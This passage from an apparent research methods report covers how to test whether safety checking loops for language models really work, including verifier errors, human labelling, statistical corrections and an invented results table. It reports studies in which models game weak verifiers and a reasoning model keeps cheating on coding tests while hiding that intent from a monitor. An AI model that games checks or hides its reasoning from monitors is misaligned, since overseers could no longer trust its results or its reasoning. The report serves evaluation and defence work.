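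The researchers also tested a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass the check with a wrong answer by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier approved 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

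This verifier was unusually easy to fool. The hint supplied the hack, and 30% of the examples used to prepare the model were hacks. The result shows that a model can get an almost perfect score from the training judge while failing almost completely, though it doesn't suggest that WaltzRL collapsed in this way.

Moya and colleagues also prove that a monitor cannot detect the problem from the training record alone. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in a case where every approved answer is correct and a case where some are hacks, the rewards and parameter changes will also be the same. A monitor that has only this record will therefore raise the alarm equally often in both cases. The proof assumes that the monitor has no other information about which answers are correct, so it doesn't apply to a person who reads the answers.

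*Audits*, which reveal whether an approved answer is actually correct, can supply the missing information. The researchers used audits to find the parameter changes that made known hacks less likely, then removed the part of each change that would have affected how fast approvals rose. On the test, 97.2% of answers were correct when the researchers audited every approved answer, and 95.2% were correct when they audited a random quarter. The proof behind this method assumes that audits are accurate and that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but safety judges do reject safe answers.

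### Which errors do the most damage

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of verifier error on a task where a program can calculate the true score. Access rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and a model had to explain the decision. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program could determine exactly which features mattered to each decision.

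The researchers trained a model with four billion parameters against each verifier for 150 steps and scored it on rules it had not seen. Before training, its true score was 0.731. Where a row shows two numbers, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier used for training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One access rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model lists the features cited | 0.865 |
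| Related features treated as the same | 0.844, 0.806 |
| 5% random error for each feature | 0.821 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Rewards citing the relevant features, with no penalty for extras | 0.692 |
| 15% random error for each feature | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| 30% random error for each feature | 0.641 |

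The verifier that checked whether the cited features were enough was easy to exploit, because citing nearly every feature is always enough. The model learned to do this, and one explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. In one run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

Checking only the decision failed for a different reason. The model almost always got the decision right, so every answer in a group usually received the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

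The higher error rates left the model below its starting score, so Arunkumar and colleagues seem to understate the harm when they say that random errors merely dilute learning. An error rate of 15% for each of ten features is also a much larger disturbance than it sounds, because it affects about 80% of answers.

The researchers could largely predict the type of failure by testing the verifier before training. They measured how often it ranked the worse of two explanations higher and whether it usually scored explanations too high or too low. At the same rate of ranking errors, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low, after adjusting for steps that taught the model nothing. This is probably because a verifier that scores too high can consistently reward a bad habit, while one that scores too low mostly withholds rewards from good answers. WildGuard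 scored too high on the disguised Chinese questions.

The size of the damage is uncertain. The verifier that rewarded citing nearly everything lowered the model's score by 0.218 points compared with exact rewards in the original experiment, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten further runs with different software and settings. The drop exceeded two standard errors in seven of those ten runs. The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller drops, but none accounted for them.

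The language model judge did no measurable harm, but this was a single run. It only had to list the features that an explanation cited, which is much easier than deciding whether an answer is dangerous.

These studies kept the verifier fixed while the generator learned. An older approach, the prover-verifier game, trains both. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI had a strong model write solutions to school maths problems for a smaller verifier. The strong model sometimes earned rewards for correct solutions and sometimes for wrong ones that fooled the verifier. The verifier then learned from both. Over time, the honest solutions became easier for people to check, while the deceptive ones became harder to catch. Training the verifier required known answers, which safety questions often lack.

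### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check it for cheating. But penalizing a model for what it writes there can teach it to stop mentioning the cheating. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025). They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks, where it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model checked the reasoning for signs of cheating, and the researchers lowered the reward when it found any.

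With too much of this training, the model kept cheating but hid its intention from the second model. Anyone who counted only the cheating that the model openly discussed would have thought the penalty was working. Baker and colleagues advise developers not to put strong training pressure on written reasoning.

These experiments show how a reward can damage evidence that a later checker would need, but they covered only coding tasks, so they can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. ShallowDefend also trains what a model writes before it answers, because its rule rewards the written decision. But the outside judges in that work saw only the replies, so a change in the written assessment alone could not explain the safety gains.

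## How to test whether a gain is real

A convincing experiment compares several versions of the system, called *arms*, and uses scorers that had no part in producing the answers. A score from the loop's own checker can't settle whether the loop works. Comparing the loop only with an unprotected generator is better, but it doesn't show which part of the loop made the difference.

### The arms

One arm of the experiment runs the full loop. The table lists the other arms and the explanation each can rule out if the full loop does better than that arm.

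| Arm | What happens after the first draft | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | The system delivers the draft | The answers would have been as safe without the loop |
| Blocking only | The system shows a refusal if the checker rejects the draft | Rejecting bad drafts accounts for the whole gain |
| Resampling at equal compute | The generator writes new drafts, using as much computation as the loop | Extra attempts account for the gain |
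| Uninformative feedback | The generator rewrites a rejected draft after a generic message | Any request to rewrite would have worked as well |
| Full loop, different checker | The loop runs with a checker from another developer | The gain depends on one particular checker |

If the full loop is no safer than blocking, the only case for rewriting is that its answers are more useful.

Equal compute matters because loops use much more of it than a single draft. INDICT, the loop with two critics for computer code, took three to four times as long as writing the code once, so a fair resampling arm would get three or four drafts per task. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) instead removes critique from a loop that refines answers to maths problems. With critique, a small Qwen model scored 6.67% rather than 0% on a 30-problem contest, and 58.0% rather than 55.6% on a set of 500 problems. The paper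 concludes that critique does more than use up extra computation. But the contest gain amounts to two problems, and removing critique normally also removes the computation it used.

One control gives the generator uninformative feedback, so that it still gets a message and still rewrites its answer. The message should state the safety policy, since the instruction to remove harm may produce much of the gain by itself. Another option is to give the generator a critique written for a different answer, which keeps the length and tone of real feedback.

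A biology study shows why this arm is worth including. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) tested a system in which a language model edited a predictive model and also chose what to measure next. Across 36 sets of laboratory measurements, the full system did no better than random edits. However, when the measurements were chosen at random, the language model's edits beat no edits on 31 of the 36 sets. Without the separate arms, the researchers could have credited the full system with a gain that random edits also produce, or missed the part that worked.

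Where possible, all arms of an experiment should start from the same first drafts, so that luck in the first draft doesn't favour one of them. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) also gives different models the same draft and the same exact feedback, which isolates how well each model uses the feedback. To test a critic, the experimenter would instead keep the generator fixed and change the critic.

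### Who scores the answers

The in-loop judge's score is worth reporting because the gap between it and the human score shows how much of the apparent gain is false. The other scores should come from judges built on different model families, from people, and from direct checks, such as running the code or reading an agent's action log. WaltzRL's results all came from the classifier used to train it, while ShallowDefend's came mostly from judges that were not used in its training.

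Human labellers should not know which arm produced an answer or what any judge decided about it. People who see a verdict first may confirm it.

One held-out judge is not enough. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) had eight automatic evaluators score the same 1,040 responses to attacks on two Llama models. People found 48 of the responses harmful, or 4.6%, while the evaluators' harm rates for the two models ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 responses, and the other 112 included 39 of the 48 harmful ones. Labelling every disputed response is therefore an efficient use of people's time, as long as they also label a random sample of the rest.

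A judge can estimate the overall rate of harmful responses almost correctly while missing most of them. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 45 others. In total it flagged 58 responses, or 5.6%, which is close to the true rate, but only 13 of those 58 were harmful.

Direct checks also need testing. Jiang (2026), in *Rewarding Success as Risk*, examined a public robot safety leaderboard whose software adds a penalty when an object falls. When Jiang ran the released version with a robot that never moved, it reported that untouched teapots had fallen in 87% of trials, because it compared their positions with the wrong starting point. It also applied the penalty only when the robot completed its task, so more capable robots looked more dangerous. Before an experiment begins, researchers could test a language model checker in a similar way by giving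 it refusals, blank answers and a few answers known to be unsafe.

Every safety figure should be reported with figures for over-refusal and usefulness. In *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) describe how easily doing less can look like an improvement. Their tool explains security flaws in code, and one measure is the share of explanations that cite only things in the evidence. A shorter prompt seemed to raise that share from 56% to 72%, but the calculation left out eight of the 80 new explanations, which cited nothing. With those included, the share was 65%. The shorter prompt also made the advice on fixing the flaw worse in 12 cases and better in none.

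### Correcting for a judge's errors

If an experimenter knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, it is possible to work backwards from its verdicts to the true unsafe rate. Let u be the true unsafe rate, r the judge's recall and f its false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share r of the unsafe answers and a share f of the safe ones, so it flags ru + f(1 − u) of all answers. *Specificity* is the share of safe answers that the judge approves, or 1 − f. Solving for u gives

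u = (observed + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1),

where "observed" is the share of answers that the judge flags.

In the first table of this report, the checker rejected 12.5% of the answers, with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The formula gives 0.075 / 0.75, or 10%, which is the true rate.

Rogan and Gladen proposed the formula in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language model judges, with the error rates estimated from human-labelled answers. In the paper's simulations, 95% confidence intervals around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true value, while intervals around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time.

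The correction works badly with a poor judge. On the disguised Chinese questions, WildGuard had a recall of 23% and a specificity of 97%, so the denominator is 0.20. A one-point error in the observed rate therefore becomes a five-point error in the estimate. PolyGuard's denominator is negative because it flagged safe answers more often than unsafe ones.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* used a simpler correction that needs labels only for flagged answers. It multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the share of flagged answers that were truly harmful. This adjustment moved the attack with up to 10,000 attempts from first place to last. It removes false alarms but can't add back the harmful answers the judge missed.

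### Why the correction fails after a loop

The 1978 formula assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled answers as on the answers being scored. A loop breaks that assumption because it rewrites the unsafe answers its checker catches and leaves the ones the checker misses.

In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, the checker's recall was 90% on the first drafts, but it approved all 1,000 final answers, 75 of them unsafe. Using the old recall, the formula gives

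(0 + 1 − 1) / (0.9 + 1 − 1) = 0,

although the true rate is 7.5%. Using the checker's recall on the final answers, which is zero, gives zero divided by zero, because verdicts that are all the same contain no information about which answers are unsafe.

A held-out judge's recall can fall if rewriting changes the style of unsafe answers or if the judge shares the checker's blind spots, so the experimenter needs to measure the error rates again on the final answers. People need to label approved answers as well as rejected ones, because all the missed harm is in the approved answers.

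The judge's error rates also need to be measured separately for each arm. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares a Gemma model with a Qwen model on biology questions. Gemma was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting both models with the same error rates increased the apparent gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. A judge's error rates can also differ between an unprotected generator and a rewriting loop, even when the same model writes the answers in both.

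### How many answers people need to label

The most dependable estimate comes from people labelling a random sample of the final answers. If a share p of n labelled answers is unsafe, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 400 answers and an unsafe rate of 7.5%, the margin is about 2.6 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many labels.

If people find no unsafe answers in the sample, the true rate could still be above zero. When the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound. If people find none in 400 answers, the rate could still be as high as about 0.75% at that confidence level. On a service with a million answers a day, that would be 7,500 unsafe answers daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% requires labeling about 3,000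 answers and finding none unsafe.

These figures assume a random sample. Labelling only the most convenient answers, or only those a judge flagged, can give a badly wrong rate unless the analysis adjusts for how the answers were chosen.

### Combining human labels with a judge's verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small human sample to correct a judge's verdicts on a much larger set of answers. In its simplest form, the estimate is

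(the judge's rate on all answers) + (the human rate − the judge's rate on the labelled sample).

Suppose a loop produces 10,000 final answers and a held-out judge flags 4.5% of them. People label a random 400 and find 7.5% unsafe, while the judge flags 4.0% of the same 400. The estimated unsafe rate for all 10,000 answers is 4.5 + (7.5 − 4.0), or 8.0%. The judge flagged a slightly smaller share of the sample than of the whole set, which suggests the sample contained slightly too few unsafe answers.

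The method stays accurate even with a very poor judge, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample of the final ones. If the in-loop checker approves everything, the estimate is 0 + (7.5 − 0) = 7.5, the same as the estimate from the human labels alone.

How much a better judge helps depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the human labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human labels that the combination is worth. With n labelled answers out of N, it is

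n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)).

The counts in *What Counts as Attack Success?* give a ρ² of about 0.44 for the HarmBench classifier and 0.04 for OpenAI's moderation tool. With 10,000 answers, 400 labels would be as informative as about 700 if combined with the first judge, and about 420 with the second. The moderation tool came closer to the true overall rate, but it is much less useful here because the answers it flagged were usually the wrong ones. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use.

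Arawjo also warns against skipping the correction even when a judge agrees well with people. In one simulated setting, a judge had a kappa of 0.81 with human labels, yet about 37% of tests on its raw verdicts found a difference that did not exist, compared with the intended 5%. This can happen when a judge is more lenient towards one arm than the other.

In one of Arawjo's constructed examples, a judge that favoured long texts compared two styles of written feedback, one of them shorter. The shorter style trailed by 0.08 points out of 25 in the raw scores. After correction with 15 human labels per style, it led by 1.43 points, close to the true lead of 1.5. Rewriting loops also tend to change the length and tone of answers, so a judge's bias can distort their scores in the same way.

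Arawjo generally advises collecting at least 30 human labels per arm, but rare harms require many more. If 1% of answers are unsafe, a sample of 30 will contain no unsafe answers about 74% of the time. The judge's developers must also not have tuned it on the labelled answers, because it would then look more accurate on those answers than it is on others.

Using a judge model doesn't always reduce the human labelling needed. Lee and colleagues compared their corrected estimates with estimates from human labels alone, using the same number of labelled test answers. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat the human labels alone. A small GPT model was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) makes a related proposal to use a single statistical model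 to measure the judges' biases and answer a study's main question together.

### Comparing two arms prompt by prompt

When two arms answer the same prompts, only the prompts on which their results differ help to choose between them. The *exact McNemar test* uses only those prompts.

In the first test of Intel's Enmo Safety wrapper on GPT-5.3-Codex, the wrapper fixed four items, broke ten and left the other 136 unchanged. If the wrapper made no difference overall, each of the 14 changes would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like a coin flip. The chance of four or fewer heads in 14 flips is 1,471 / 16,384, or about 9%. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.18, the figure that Khan and colleagues report.

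This result is not significant by the usual standard of p below 0.05, but that doesn't show that the wrapper was harmless. With 14 changes, the split would have to be 12 to 2 or more extreme to reach significance. A test four times as large with the same proportions, 16 fixed and 40 broken, would have given a p of about 0.002.

No result can be significant with fewer than six changes, because even five in the same direction give p = 0.06. This seriously limits safety tests, because most answers are safe under every arm. Running each prompt several times helps average out the generator's randomness, but the repeated runs are not independent prompts. Khan and colleagues handled this by taking a majority vote over the runs for each item.

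### Deciding on the test in advance

An experimenter who chooses the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that shows a gain. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, one judge scored the responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as harmful gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

*Preregistration* means writing down the plan before collecting the results. For a checking loop, the plan should name the main comparison, the safety policy, the judges and their thresholds, the number of human labels, and the largest acceptable rise in over-refusal. Ghifiardi and Rachman published such a plan for a loop they had not yet run. In their plan, an independent evaluator sets the thresholds and holds the test data, so that the loop is never used to grade its own performance.

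Preregistration can also help confirm a suspicious pattern. After finding the fault in the robot leaderboard, Jiang preregistered a plan and ran two robot models again with new random seeds. As predicted, switching from the old scoring software to the new reversed which model looked safer, even though the recorded actions were the same.

The final test set has to stay unused until the end. A guide in the *Best Practice* (2026) series from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that outside evaluators use three separate sets: two to five items for exploring, 70% to 80% of the data for tuning, and only the rest for reporting results. The guide doesn't cover tests of safeguards, but the same reasons for separating the data apply to them. The network consists of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, and its guide builds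 on a draft that NIST, the US standards agency, released in January 2026, as described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

New items are a weak test if they all use types of attack already used in the loop. Khan and colleagues kept attacks framed as fiction out of the prompts that shaped their first wrapper. On the test set, these attacks never worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 without the wrapper but worked 13.3% of the time with it, which would be two of 15 replies. To detect leaked answers, a test set can also include a few cases that a system could not pass without them.

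### Keeping the judge the same

A change in the evaluator can look like a change in the system being evaluated. One revision to the robot leaderboard's software reversed Jiang's comparison, but the leaderboard's developers labelled it a "Bug fix (non-breaking change)". Of the 30 published entries, 26 are consistent with the older, faulty software. Jiang recommends that leaderboards publish a "version card" for their evaluators.

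The model can change during a test without anyone's knowledge. While Ghifiardi and Rachman were comparing models on a laptop, the program running the models automatically replaced the files for two of them, so the later responses came from different files than the first ones. They now plan to record a digital fingerprint of the model before and after each response and to exclude any run in which the fingerprint changes.

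When a language model is the judge, the record should include its exact version, prompt, settings and threshold. It should also include every answer and verdict, so that a developer who finds a fault in the judge can score all the arms again. Khan and colleagues could not compare results from before and after they corrected their judge, so they used the corrected version for every later comparison.

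### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks measures safety against people who try each attack once and give up, but real attackers read the refusal and try something else. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than that. Anthropic's classifiers stopped most attacks on a fixed list but not every participant in the public trial.

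A fixed list of attacks can also favour the protected system. If researchers developed the attacks against the unprotected generator, some may fail against the protected system only because nobody has adapted them to it. A fairer test gives attackers the same time and number of attempts against each system and lets them see its responses. The results should show how the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts. Khan and colleagues cite SafeEvalAgent, a project in which measured safety kept falling as the tests became harder.

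### Reading a results table

The table below gives invented results for an experiment with 400 attacks and 400 harmless requests. Each number is a count out of 400, and all the arms started from the same first drafts. The in-loop judge is each arm's own checker. People labelled every answer without knowing which arm had produced it.

| Arm | Unsafe: in-loop judge | Unsafe: held-out judge | Unsafe: human labels | Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests answered usefully |
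|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 40 | 39 | 40 | 16 | 360 |
| Blocking only | 0 | 14 | 10 | 28 | 348 |
| Resampling at equal compute | 0 | 22 | 24 | 18 | 358 |
| Uninformative feedback | 0 | 19 | 33 | 34 | 334 |
| Full loop | 0 | 18 | 32 | 36 | 332 |
| Full loop, different checker | 0 | 17 | 29 | 25 | 344 |

The full loop cut the unsafe rate from 10% to zero according to its own checker, but only to 8% according to people. Suppose the loop fixed nine unsafe answers and made one safe answer unsafe after the checker wrongly rejected it. The McNemar test then gives p = 0.02, so the improvement is probably real, but it is only about two percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

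The held-out judge also exaggerated the gain, flagging 39 first drafts as unsafe but only 18 final answers. Comparing its verdicts with the human labels would show why. For example, it might have flagged 32 of the 40 unsafe first drafts (80% recall) but only 13 of the 32 unsafe final answers (41%). Correcting its final score with the error rates from the first drafts would then give an unsafe rate of 3.3%, less than half the true 8%.

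The critique itself seems to have contributed little. A generic request to rewrite left 33 unsafe answers, and the full loop left 32. If the two arms differed on nine attacks, with the full loop better on five and worse on four, p would be 1.0. The critique could still have a benefit of a point or so that this experiment is too small to detect. A different checker gave a similar result, so the small gain doesn't seem to depend on the choice of checker.

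Resampling left 24 unsafe answers and hardly affected the harmless requests. If the full loop did worse than resampling on 13 attacks and better on five, p would be 0.10, which would be only weak evidence that resampling is safer.

Blocking did better than the full loop on every measure except the in-loop score, where they tied. It released 10 unsafe answers, compared with 32 for the full loop, refused fewer harmless requests and answered more of them usefully. On these figures, a developer should drop the rewriting and choose between blocking, which releases the fewest unsafe answers, and resampling, which refuses fewer harmless requests than blocking.
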